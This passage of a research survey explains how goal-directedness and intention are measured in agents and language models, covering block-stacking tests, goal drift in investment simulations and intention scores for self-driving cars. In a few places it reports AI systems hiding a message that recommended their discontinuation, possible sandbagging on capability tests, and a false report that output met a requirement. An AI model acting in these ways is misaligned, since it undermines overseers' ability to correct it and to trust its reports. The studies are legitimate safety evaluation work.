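The assumed planner may also be wrong. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested their method on maze agents that differed from the assumed planner. The method identified the goal 73% of the time when its settings were correct, 58% for agents that acted with random noise, and 53% for agents that gave up searching sooner. When five people controlled the agent, the method was right 79% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the method only had to choose among three gems. Small errors could matter more if it had to work out exactly how much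 an agent values many different things.

*Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example of how an observer with the wrong model of a person's planning can infer the wrong goal. A person who can see only a few steps ahead goes to a nearby reward without noticing a better one further away. An observer who assumes the person's mistakes are random will conclude that the person values the nearby reward nearly as much as the distant one, or more. In simulations, using the wrong model of irrationality harmed the inference far more than the irrationality itself did.

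Mathematical results on the size of such errors point in different directions. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when actions vary continuously, an agent can behave almost exactly as the observer assumes and still lead the observer to a badly wrong reward function. But their proof uses an artificial agent whose behaviour differs from the model at precisely the actions the observer happens to see. They also prove a more hopeful result:

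average error in the inferred reward ≤ (2/c) × average difference between real and assumed behaviour

The error is the squared distance between the true and inferred reward settings, and c measures how sharply behaviour distinguishes between rewards. Improving the model of the planner therefore reliably lowers the limit on the error. The bound requires behaviour to respond to rewards in a regular way. For example, making chocolate more rewarding should never lead someone who already prefers it to switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues found that many common biases meet this condition, but that a simple navigation problem violates it.

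Skalse and Abate (2024) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They analysed the standard models of behaviour and found that even very mild errors in them can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. This is compatible with Hong and colleagues' guarantee, which depends on an extra condition. Without some reason to think that an agent meets that condition, we can't trust the inferred goal just because our model of the agent's planning is nearly correct.

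### Robots and language models

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) applies this kind of inference to robotics. A robot arm infers what a person wants from one to three demonstrations of a task, such as sorting coloured blocks into matching bowls. A model trained on images and text proposes intentions, written as short programs. A planner then scores each one by how sensible the demonstration would have been if the person had that intention. A detour is evidence for an intermediate goal only if a more direct route would have been better without that goal.

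The system recovered the right intention from a single demonstration in three out of four tasks. With three demonstrations, its plans for new scenes succeeded 57% of the time, compared with 10% when the researchers removed the scoring step. There were only four tasks, but the gap is large, and the version without scoring never recovered the intention.

Language models can play a similar role. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes an agent's possible preferences and estimates how likely the agent's actions would be under each one. The method then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each preference is, given those actions. *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) applies the same idea to a robot that must infer what its human partner is trying to build.

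In all these systems, the language model helps the observer. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead observed a language model acting as the agent. They had gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a 9 by 9 grid. They inferred how much it valued each situation from its moves, assuming that it steps towards the neighbouring situation it values most, except for some random noise.

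The inferred values predicted only 29% of the agent's moves in new situations when it had to answer immediately and 45% when it could reason first, compared with 25% for guessing. In a separate test with four rooms, the same method predicted 45% of the agent's moves, but when trained on optimal moves instead, it predicted 96% of them. The method could learn sensible values for a grid, but the language model did not behave much like a noisy pursuer of such values. This supports Arghal and colleagues' view that the assumptions behind noise models are unlikely to hold for language-model agents.

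Okcu and colleagues also calculated how much value each move lost relative to the best one, given what the agent's activations revealed about its situation. The average loss fell from 0.47 to 0.27 when the agent reasoned first, which they interpret as its actions becoming more consistent with its beliefs and preferences. But the inferred values fail to predict more than half of the agent's moves, so some of the loss may come from errors in those values. They acknowledge that the inferred values are not necessarily the model's true values.

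In three cases, the language model chose to walk into a wall even though it correctly answered that the way was blocked when asked separately. Searching further ahead would not have helped, because the wall was right next to the model's position. In Alanqary and colleagues' model, this could only be classed as a slip. Three cases prove little, but they suggest that a model of planning based on human mistakes may misclassify a language model's mistakes.

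## Language models stacking blocks: effort measured against ability

Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's ability separately so that they can tell limited ability from limited effort. They break a task into steps, test the agent on each step alone, and calculate how well it would do on the whole task if it performed every step as well as it did in those tests. If it does worse than that, they count the shortfall as ability it didn't use. They tried this on eight language models in spring 2025, using simulated building blocks.

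### The formula

An agent's return, R, is a number for how well it does on one attempt at a task, such as the height of the tower it builds. Everitt and colleagues define capability-conditioned goal-directedness (GD) as:

GD = ( E[R_π] − E[R_π₀] ) / ( max E[R_π′] − E[R_π₀] )

E means the average over many attempts. π is the agent's actual policy, and π₀ picks actions uniformly at random. The maximum is over every policy π′ open to an agent with the same relevant abilities. The numerator is how far the agent beats chance, and the denominator is how far it would beat chance if it made full use of its abilities.

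Suppose an agent has to build a tower from two of five blocks, whose heights are random numbers between 5 and 10 cm. Two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. An agent that measures blocks imprecisely might average 17 cm if it did its best, which is 2 cm above the random average. If it averages 16.5 cm, which is 1.5 cm above random, its GD is 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75. Compared with a perfect builder, it would score only 1.5 ÷ 2.5, or 0.6. If the random average were not subtracted, an agent that chose blocks at random would score nearly 0.9.

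A GD of 1 means the agent uses its abilities fully, even if it does the task imperfectly. A GD of 0 means it does no better than chance. An agent that does worse than chance gets a negative score, so GD, unlike MEG, distinguishes Mouse C from a mouse that always finds the cheese. A score above 1 means the researchers have underestimated the agent's ability, since an agent cannot do better than its ability allows.

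Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that adjusting for ability could in theory handle cases like their mouse and the black hole. But when an agent can't affect a goal, every policy does equally well, so full effort does no better than chance and the formula for GD divides zero by zero. GD is therefore undefined for such a goal, whereas MEG is zero.

### From measuring errors to a tower

In the Information Gathering task, the agent must build the tallest tower it can from two of the available blocks without knowing their heights. It can measure any block, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of a tenth of the block's height, so about a third of the readings of an 8 cm block are wrong by more than 0.8 cm. The instructions explain that readings may be noisy, that taking several helps, and that the agent can take as many as it likes. Averaging four readings halves the typical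 error, and averaging sixteen cuts it to a quarter.

To find out how well a model can measure, Everitt and colleagues set it a separate task, Height Estimation, in which its only job is to report the height of one block. They record its errors over many attempts and use them in a simulation:

1. Take the true heights of the blocks from one of the model's attempts at the tower task.
2. For each block, pick one of the model's recorded errors at random and add it to the true height.
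3. Choose the two blocks that now look tallest and note how tall a tower they really make.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the average.

For example, if the blocks are 9.0, 8.5 and 8.2 cm tall and the errors are +0.1, −0.3 and +0.2 cm, the last two swap places in the ranking. The simulated agent then builds a tower of 17.2 cm instead of 17.5 cm. The average height of all the simulated towers is the performance expected from full effort. For the baseline, the simulation picks two blocks at random.

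A commenter in *GDM paper*, an online discussion of the study, found it unclear how to calculate GD for a task with only one subtask. For such a task, the study simulates an agent that chooses and stacks the blocks perfectly once it has its estimates. If a model makes mistakes in stacking, that also counts as ability it didn't use.

The other three tasks involve dividing all the blocks between two towers so that the lower tower is as tall as possible:

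| Task | What the agent has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Effort | Name the best division, knowing the heights | Listing divisions, calculating tower heights, picking the best from a list |
| Plan and Execute | Find the best division and build it, knowing the heights | The same three, and building a given pair of towers |
| Combined | Find the best division and build it, without knowing the heights | The same four, and estimating heights |

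Three blocks can be divided in 3 ways, four blocks in 7, and five blocks in 15. In the listing test, the environment keeps prompting the model for another division until it offers no more. The simulated agent for Cognitive Effort considers as many random divisions as the model listed, misjudges their heights as often as the model did, and makes the model's typical mistakes when choosing among them.

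Plan and Execute also tests whether the agent can cope with disruption. A random action replaces one in five of the agent's actions, and one in five replies from the environment includes an irrelevant Wikipedia passage. The separate test of building has the same disruptions, so they lower both the actual result and the estimate of what full effort would achieve.

### What the eight models did

Everitt and colleagues tested three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o), three from Google (Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash) and two from Anthropic (Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet). Each model attempted 30 random versions of every task and subtask, with three, four and five blocks. They excluded attempts that ran too long, usually around 100 steps, which happened mainly with smaller models. They also tried models trained to reason at length, but these often made up the environment's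 replies.

All eight models are long out of date, and there seem to be no published GD scores for their successors. The scores are now mainly of historical interest, but their patterns raise questions that also apply to newer models.

Most of the models did not fully use their abilities, especially on tasks that involved measuring. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when it had to build towers than when it only had to estimate a height. Measuring less can be sensible. In one attempt with four blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, measured the two that looked tallest three more times, and built the best possible tower. But most models also built worse towers than they could have. In an attempt at the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. Three readings were within 0.7 cm of each other, which is less than the typical error, and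 another was 11.32 cm, taller than any of the blocks could be. The model wrote that it should probably measure the blocks again, but it didn't, and it built a poor pair of towers.

No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had very high GD scores on it because they built as well during the full task as in the separate test. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o built the requested towers almost perfectly in the separate test but did no better than the other models on the full task, so their scores were lower. Everitt and colleagues speculate that models may be less likely to rush the final step. That might explain why the two leading models did better at building than at measuring, but not why the OpenAI models lost their advantage on the full task.

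The models ranked in roughly the same order of goal-directedness on all four tasks, and this order did not simply match their ability. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. They also tried to change it by prompting Gemini 2.0 Flash in the Information Gathering task. Telling the model to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" made them worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model did far worse than the simulation predicted for full effort.

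### Missing effort or a missing ability?

The subtask tests have to cover every ability the whole task needs. Otherwise, a model that can do each step but not organise them will get a low GD score however hard it tries. Everitt and colleagues checked the models' written reasoning and found that the models nearly always had the right general approach, such as measuring the blocks before deciding how to stack them. However, the models needed a hint that their first idea for dividing the blocks might not be the best.

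Another possibility was that the models got worse as the conversation got longer. To test this, the researchers took the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to do the whole task themselves, so length alone doesn't explain the shortfall. (Gemini 1.5 Flash was a partial exception.) But in this test the models also didn't have to decide what to do next or when to move on, so the improvement could come from that as well as from greater effort on each step.

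Work on newer models makes this explanation more plausible. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tested whether agents with a fixed budget would make a few reusable tools instead of many single-use ones. Four models, including Claude Opus and GPT-5.6 Sol, chose almost perfectly when the problem was an abstract text exercise, but not when they had to write the tools as scripts. Wang and Xu also trained an open model on the abstract version, and it learned to handle new wordings but got no better with scripts. They call the gap a limit of capability, whereas Everitt and colleagues' method would count a similar gap as a lack of goal-directedness.

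The same thing happens in longer tasks. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), agents reliably completed several stages of an analysis when given each one separately, but often failed at the same stages when they had to do the whole analysis. An early stage, tracking animals' bodies, was too hard for all of them. Even when the researchers supplied the correct tracking data, the agents failed at the final stage every time. According to *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agents' failures, skill at the parts of a task often doesn't carry over to the whole.

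Knowing when to stop measuring may be a separate ability too. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of how well agents write software documentation, suggests that weakness in this ability is one reason agents stop investigating too soon. It cites a study in which search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of cases. Height Estimation tests when a model stops measuring, but only for a single block, which is easier than deciding whether five rough estimates are good enough to choose between towers.

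The effect of encouragement is the best evidence that lack of effort explains some of the shortfall, because telling a model to "really go for it" doesn't teach it anything about blocks. The model might still take the phrase as a hint that the task needs more measurements than it would otherwise make. The experiment also covered only one model and one task, so it can't show how much of the shortfall across the study was due to effort.

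### When the subtask doesn't get full effort either

A subtask test shows a model's ability only if the model tries. If a model takes one careless reading in Height Estimation and one careless reading per block in the tower task, it will seem to be doing its best but measuring poorly, and its goal-directedness (GD) will be close to 1.

Everitt and colleagues assume that small subtasks take less motivation than large tasks. They argue that if this were false, models would either seem fully goal-directed or fall short only because of the length of the conversation, and neither happened. This shows that models did relatively better on the subtasks, but not that they did their best. Everitt and colleagues also treat the number of measurements in Height Estimation as a sign of goal-directedness, because models can stop whenever they like and each extra reading helps less than the one before. Ranking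 models by this number gives roughly the same order as ranking them by GD. But if the differences in number reflect differences in effort, the less motivated models were not showing their full ability in the test meant to measure it, and their true GD is even lower than their score.

The reverse can also happen. A model may try harder on a larger task than on its parts, or detect a mistake in one step while working on the next. Everitt and colleagues adjusted the instructions to make this less likely.

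A model's best performance is harder to define now that users can choose how much it reasons. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that higher settings often make agents check their work more, without reliably improving the results. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol on its highest setting wrongly reported that its output met a numerical requirement, while a run on a low setting passed. Anyone measuring goal-directedness in such models would at least have to use the same setting for the subtasks and the whole task. The highest setting might not give the best estimate of ability.

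A low score may also reflect a competing goal. Developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring each block twenty times. Everitt and colleagues accept this and compare it to people and animals, who also weigh a task against other goals such as saving energy. GD measures commitment to the instructed goal, whatever the reason for falling short. *InnovatorBench* (2025), a test of agents doing AI research, gives a more serious example. An agent stopped a training run that needed about 10 hours, although it knew it had roughly 21 hours left. *InnovatorBench* calls this impatience, but a trained habit of finishing quickly or poor reasoning about time might also explain it.

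### High scores and tasks that don't split

The main post in *GDM paper* criticises the tests for being too easy. It puts Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet above 95% and GPT-4 above 70%, which leaves little room to show whether later models are more goal-directed. Everitt and colleagues stress that even the best models seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks with unknown heights, though they couldn't be certain. Both descriptions fit the results, but the first matters more for tracking progress over time.

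The same post points out that GD works only for tasks that split cleanly into parts, and only if one can calculate performance on the whole from performance on the parts. Stacking blocks meets both conditions, but writing a report or negotiating a contract doesn't, because there is no formula for how good the result should be given an agent's skill at each step. Everitt and colleagues reply that a model's goal-directedness on tasks that split should also be informative about its goal-directedness on those that don't. The similar rankings support this only for tasks involving blocks, and the researchers suggest that a proper study would need hundreds of tasks in dozens of fields.

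The post nevertheless suggests using the measure in safety testing. A low score could be a sign that a model isn't trying in a test of dangerous abilities, or is even failing on purpose, so that the test underestimates what it can do. The measure would detect this only if the model held back more on the whole task than on its parts, since a model that deliberately failed at both could get a perfect score.

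Other researchers have tried to separate intention from success without splitting the task. *Just Do It!?* (2025) gives computer-operating agents tasks where they ought to stop, for instance because continuing would be unsafe or impossible. It separately scores whether an agent decides to carry on and whether it succeeds. On average, the agents decided to carry on 80.8% of the time. One OpenAI agent did so in 73.3% of cases but completed the action in only 43.3%. This method doesn't require a prediction of ideal performance, but judging intention from an agent's written reasoning works only if that reasoning reflects what drives the agent.

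A simpler approach is to ask models how motivated they are. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models that reported more motivation for a task tended to write longer answers, which another language model rated more highly for both quality and effort. But a model might report more motivation for tasks it is good at, so the correlation doesn't separate effort from ability either.

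### Persistence and drift

Everitt and colleagues also tested persistence, which psychologists often use as a sign of motivation in people. They asked models to build a tower of 15 blocks. The tower collapsed at a certain height, and the model could then rebuild it or give up. Models with higher GD scores were generally more willing to rebuild, although the Gemini models didn't fit the pattern.

However, persistence can be mindless. Everitt and colleagues note that language models sometimes get stuck repeating the same action, which inflates the number of measurements they take. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) found that agents using search tools rarely based the decision to stop on their own judgement of the evidence. Giving one small model permission to answer without evidence made it stop sooner but did not improve its decisions about when to stop.

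Too much persistence can also get in the way of a goal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a game in which players fill nets with different animals and can switch to another animal when the offers change. People tend to stick with an animal long after it would be better to switch. GPT-5 persisted even more than people and filled fewer nets, although it chose just as well as they did once it switched.

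Another kind of persistence is keeping to a goal under pressure to abandon it. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues had language models manage investments for a fictional firm. They instructed each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and each stock suited only one of these goals. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent received emails and news articles that pushed it towards the other goal without telling it to switch.

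The drift score compares this with a run without pressure. If an agent puts 80% of its available budget into the right stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.2. The run without pressure serves the same purpose as the subtasks in GD, because it shows that the agent can pick the right stocks.

With a simple statement of the goal, the four models drifted by 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and by 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling them that this was their "one and only goal" and that they should ignore the other greatly reduced the drift. In a harder version, the agents had to pursue profit temporarily before returning to their main goal of low emissions and selling their high-emission stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases never drifted in 240 runs, but in the hardest setting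 it kept most of the stocks it should have sold.

Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. When they deleted the conversation but kept the portfolio, agents with larger and more complicated portfolios did not drift more, so the problem lay in the record of the agents' past behaviour, not in the complexity of the portfolios. When the researchers replaced the agents' earlier replies with meaningless text, agents given more of it did worse afterwards, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their previous replies. The researchers regard this explanation as suggestive because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant.

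In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with later models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Apart from small fluctuations, none drifted under pressure alone, but many did when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. In the longest version, most models recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the old stocks.

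Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions clearly covered the whole budget and the same models had recovered fully in other settings. This is the same reasoning as in GD, where a model shows an ability in one place and fails to use it in another. However, some of what looked like drift was uncertainty about what the goal required. With less explicit instructions, GPT-5 mini often fell short, but it followed the goal consistently once they stated that the budget included existing stocks.

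### Changing one thing at a time

If a model does something in one situation but not in another that is no harder, lack of ability is probably not the reason. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) uses such comparisons to study "unsanctioned" behaviour, meaning actions that people would disapprove of. In one scenario, a model chooses which messages a chief executive should see, and one message recommends discontinuing the model.

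They argue that how often a model hides the message is hard to interpret by itself. The model might be protecting itself, or the scenario might be so contrived that it could lead the model to do almost anything. Removing the threat to the model and checking whether it still hides the message helps distinguish these explanations.

Järviniemi and colleagues varied 12 features across 11 scenarios. Six were strategic, such as whether the model faced a threat, whether its goals conflicted with people's, and whether the action would achieve anything. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text. They collected 628,653 responses from 23 models and estimated how much each feature multiplied the odds of unsanctioned behaviour. On this scale, a rise from 1% to 2% counts about the same as one from 33% to 50%, since both roughly double the odds.

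Unsanctioned behaviour was so rare at first that the researchers had to redesign the scenarios to produce more of it. This can bias the results. If researchers adjust a scenario containing a threat until a model misbehaves, that model will probably misbehave less in any altered version, whether or not the threat was the cause. To reduce this risk, the researchers made their adjustments using random combinations of features and randomly chosen models. The scenarios are still unusual, and some models, especially the Claude 4.5 family, often remarked that they might be in a test.

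Strategic features accounted for slightly over half of the variation explained by the 12 features. Giving the model a goal, or making its goals conflict with people's, had some of the largest effects. When either had a clear effect in a particular model and scenario, it increased unsanctioned behaviour 92% of the time. Some of this behaviour had innocent reasons. In one scenario, recent Claude models almost always sent an email their user had asked for unless there was a conflict of goals. When they didn't send it, they had often stopped to ask the user for clarification.

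Whether the action would work made little difference to what the models did. This is surprising for a goal-directed agent, which would have no reason to hide a message if the company was going to discontinue it anyway. Järviniemi and colleagues see this as some evidence that the models were not acting mainly for the consequences. However, the scenarios often had several paragraphs on threats and conflicts, and subtler clues about whether an action would work, so the models may have missed those clues.

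## A self-driving car's collision: tests of intention

A self-driving car hits a pedestrian on a wet road after a parked truck blocked its view. The crash could be an accident, the result of careless design, or what the car's software was working towards. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, propose telling these apart by comparing the car's driving with the safest and the most dangerous driving possible in the same situation. They want to help decide who is accountable after harm happens. They define an intention as a state of the world that an agent plans towards. They claim only to find evidence of intention, because their method doesn't examine the agent's beliefs.

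### The intention quotient and the scope of agency

The method needs the car's policy and an MDP of the street. A model checker, which is a program that calculates exact probabilities in such models, then works out three chances of a collision from a given state: P_car for the car's own policy, P_max for the most dangerous allowed policy and P_min for the safest. These give two scores:

scope of agency: σ = P_max − P_min

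intention quotient: ρ = (P_car − P_min) / (P_max − P_min)

Suppose a pedestrian is about to cross. The most dangerous policy would hit the pedestrian with a probability of 0.6, the safest with 0.1, and the car's own with 0.5. The scope of agency is 0.6 − 0.1, or 0.5. The intention quotient is (0.5 − 0.1) ÷ 0.5, or 0.8, which means the car's collision probability is 80% of the way from that of the safest policy to that of the most dangerous.

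The quotient resembles the formula for GD, but a score of zero means avoiding the event as well as possible, whereas a GD of zero means doing no better than chance. A driver that ignores the pedestrian will therefore usually score somewhere in the middle.

The quotient depends on which policies are allowed. A car that never leaves its parking space never hits anyone, so allowing that policy makes ordinary drivers look worse by comparison. In the example, a driver with a collision probability of 0.2 has a quotient of 0.2, but this rises to 0.33 if staying parked is allowed. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore exclude policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres.

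On sheet ice, the probabilities might be 0.50 for the most dangerous policy, 0.48 for the safest and 0.496 for the car's own. The quotient is again 0.8, but the scope is only 0.02. If the estimate for the car's own policy were off by 0.01, the quotient would change by 0.5, whereas the same error would change it by 0.02 in the first example. A high quotient is weak evidence when the car could hardly have changed the outcome, and the quotient is undefined when the scope is zero.

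To score a whole sequence of states, the method averages the scope over the states and gives each state's quotient a weight equal to its scope. Since the quotient times the scope is P_car − P_min, this comes to:

ρ(sequence) = Σ (P_car − P_min) / Σ (P_max − P_min)

If a car has quotients of 0.9, 0.6 and 0 in three successive states with scopes of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its overall quotient, weighted by scope, is 0.72, while the plain average is 0.5. The car drives dangerously while it has a lot of influence and does its best to avoid the collision only when that hardly helps. Cano Córdoba (2025), whose doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI* develops the method further, calls such a late change "too little and too late to exonerate the agent".

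In the driving study, a scope of at least 0.5 and a quotient of at least 0.75 count as evidence of intentional behaviour. The same minimum scope with a quotient of 0.25 or less counts as evidence of non-intentional behaviour. In all other cases, there is not enough evidence for a verdict. Cano Córdoba describes these thresholds as reasonable but arbitrary, and suggests adapting them to the standard of proof, which is usually higher in criminal cases than in civil ones.

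### What the car would have done otherwise

When there is not enough evidence, the method uses similar situations, such as ones in which the car was slower, the pedestrian was visible earlier, or the road was less slippery. An expert can propose these situations, or a program can generate them by changing variables in the model. In the version that Cano Córdoba describes, the car and the pedestrian move exactly as they did in the crash while the surroundings change. The altered sequence must still be possible and end in a collision.

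The method then recalculates the probabilities at every state. On a dry road with a clear view, a careful driver could do much more to prevent the collision, so the scope is larger and the car's policy is easier to judge. The program adds five scenarios at a time until it reaches a verdict or a set limit.

### Three drivers and one crash

The simulated street is 60 metres long, and the car can reach 5 metres per second. At each step it brakes, accelerates or coasts, but on the slippery stretch the brakes and the accelerator may have no effect. The pedestrian moves partly at random but tends to use the crosswalk and keep away from the car. The model has about 120,000 states.

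The researchers wrote the car's policy by hand, so they knew that it would drive to the end of the street and hit the pedestrian if it got the chance. For the original crash, the car's quotient was 0.73 and its scope only 0.18, which was not enough evidence for a verdict. The researchers then varied the position and slipperiness of the wet stretch, the pedestrian's caution, and whether the truck was there. With five altered scenarios, the quotient was 0.78 and the scope 0.33. With twenty, they were 0.84 and 0.50, and the car was judged to show evidence of intentionally hitting the pedestrian.

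Stopping as soon as the scores cross a threshold could produce a verdict by luck in a borderline case. That is unlikely here, because the quotient was above 0.75 from the first batch onwards and only the scope was still too low.

The researchers also tested a reckless driver, which ignores the pedestrian, and a cautious one. They ran the first driver again for the comparison, with slightly different results:

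| Driver | Scenarios used | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hits the pedestrian if it can | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | Evidence of intentional behaviour |
| Reckless | 100 (the limit) | 0.53 | 0.64 | Not enough evidence |
| Cautious | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | Evidence of non-intentional behaviour |

The three drivers were practically impossible to tell apart in the original crash, but a single altered scenario with a high scope separated them clearly.

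The verdict of "not enough evidence" on the reckless driver is misleading because it covers both a car with little influence and a car with large influence but a moderate quotient. The reckless driver had the highest scope of the three, and its quotient seemed to have settled at about 0.53, so more scenarios would probably not have helped. Cano Córdoba suggests reading moderate quotients as a sign of negligence or recklessness, since a driver that wants to cause harm would wait until the pedestrian was vulnerable and a reckless one wouldn't care. But a driver that wants to cause harm and is bad at it could also get a moderate quotient.

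The scores match how the researchers designed the drivers, which shows that the method can work in a small model. Cano Córdoba notes that a more thorough test would compare the scores with people's judgements of the same drivers. Investigating a real car would also require an accurate model of the street and a way to translate the car's neural network into a policy for that model.

### More general events

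The 2023 version defines an event as a set of states, such as all those in which the car has hit the pedestrian. The thesis builds these sets from simple properties joined by "and", "or" and "not". An investigator could then ask, for example, about hitting someone while speeding or about reaching the end of the street without a collision. The scores can cover either a single sequence or all the states near an event, such as every state in which a car is close to a wall.

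Another addition defines an agent as committed to an event if, from some point in a sequence onwards, its quotient stays high whenever the event is still possible but not yet almost certain. A committed agent may give up on a goal that has become impossible, or turn to something else once success is almost certain.

The thesis also proves that the quotient for avoiding an event is one minus the quotient for reaching it, with the same scope. The chance of avoiding a collision is one minus the chance of having one, so the best and worst policies swap places. The cautious driver scores 0.14 for hitting the pedestrian and therefore 0.86 for avoiding the pedestrian. MEG, in contrast, gives the same score to an agent that always reaches an outcome and one that always avoids it. The thesis illustrates the method with the same three drivers and does not test these additions separately.

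### Poor sensors

The quotient compares an agent with the best policy available to an agent that knows the true state of the world. Suppose a self-driving taxi tries to pick up a waiting passenger. A taxi with perfect sensors could succeed 90% of the time, and one trying to avoid the passenger would still reach them 10% of the time. If a taxi with a poor camera succeeds 60% of the time, its quotient is (0.6 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1), or about 0.63. This is below the 0.75 threshold, even though the taxi is trying as hard as it can.

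One remedy is to allow only policies that the taxi could carry out with its own camera. The best of these succeeds 60% of the time, so the quotient rises to 1. But a taxi with a poor camera is also worse at avoiding the passenger. If the lowest chance it could manage is 20%, the scope falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and investigators would need more scenarios to reach a verdict. They would also have to measure separately what the camera can distinguish, as with the mice's eyesight. Cano Córdoba and colleagues let investigators restrict the allowed policies, but the only policies excluded in the driving study were those that stopped needlessly.

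Cano Córdoba lists three reasons why an agent might pursue an event imperfectly: its training ended too early, it is balancing several goals, or it learned in a model that differs from the real environment. Setting the threshold below 1 partly allows for all three. However, the score can't show whether an agent fell short because of limited ability or because it was also pursuing another goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly address this problem with bounded planners, which model how an agent with limited foresight would fail.

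Poor sensors can also raise the score. In an example from the thesis, a car misreads "30" on speed-limit signs as "80" and accelerates. Its behaviour gives evidence of intentional speeding, although it is only trying to drive as fast as the limit allows. Cano Córdoba accepts this result because other road users face the same danger either way. This is reasonable if the aim is to hold the manufacturer to account, but the quotient alone can't establish what the car was trying to do.

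### Taking away the reason

In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) define an outcome as intended if the agent would have no reason to prefer the action it took were some alternative certain to bring about the same outcome. In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He would still want to start it if Alice's car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

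For a policy π and an alternative π̂, the main condition is:

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with the outcomes fixed as π would have caused them]

U is the agent's utility and E is its average. Suppose the insurance is worth 10 to Bob and losing the garage costs him 3, so the fire is worth 7. If the money is guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 10, which meets the condition. If only the destruction of Alice's car is guaranteed, doing nothing is worth 0, which doesn't meet it.

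People often act for several reasons at once. Suppose Alice gives 6 to charity and gets three benefits, each worth 4 to her: helping people, looking good to her friends and a tax deduction. Donating is worth 12 − 6, or 6. Keeping the money is worth 4 if one benefit is guaranteed anyway and 8 if two are, so two must be guaranteed to remove her reason for donating. Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended if it belongs to a smallest set of outcomes that would remove the reason to act if guaranteed. Any two of the benefits form such a set, so Alice intends all three. She also receives the charity's newsletter, but she does not intend that outcome because it belongs to no such set.

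This definition distinguishes cases that the intention quotient treats alike. A car that cares only about speed might drive in almost the most dangerous way possible and get a high quotient for collisions. But guaranteeing a collision would not make slower driving any better for the car, so the collision is a side effect by Ward and colleagues' definition. The definition also depends on what the agent believes. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis doesn't know who the pedestrian is, so he doesn't intend to kill his uncle in that way. By the same reasoning, the car that misreads the signs does not intend to speed.

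Researchers usually can't read an agent's beliefs and utilities, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test that fixes the outcome and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They prove that the test agrees with the definition if the agent responds optimally to every change and changes its behaviour only when it gains from it. An agent that is too unskilled to respond may therefore fail the test even if it intended the outcome.

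Ward and colleagues first apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game where the player has to reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it still went to the right-hand end, so getting the coin was not its reason for going there. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, no longer headed for the end when the coin was in front of it. They conclude that this agent did intend to get the coin.

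They also tried the test on GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about taking aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended aspirin, which suggests that it had intended to get them help. In another conversation, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It gave no hints if the user had already said the word, but still gave them if the user had said "apple".

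A third example is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or the mention may have led it to put more weight on avoiding harm. Either way, the added sentence did more than guarantee that the user would know how to make the explosive, so the refusal doesn't show why GPT-4 translated the instructions the first time.

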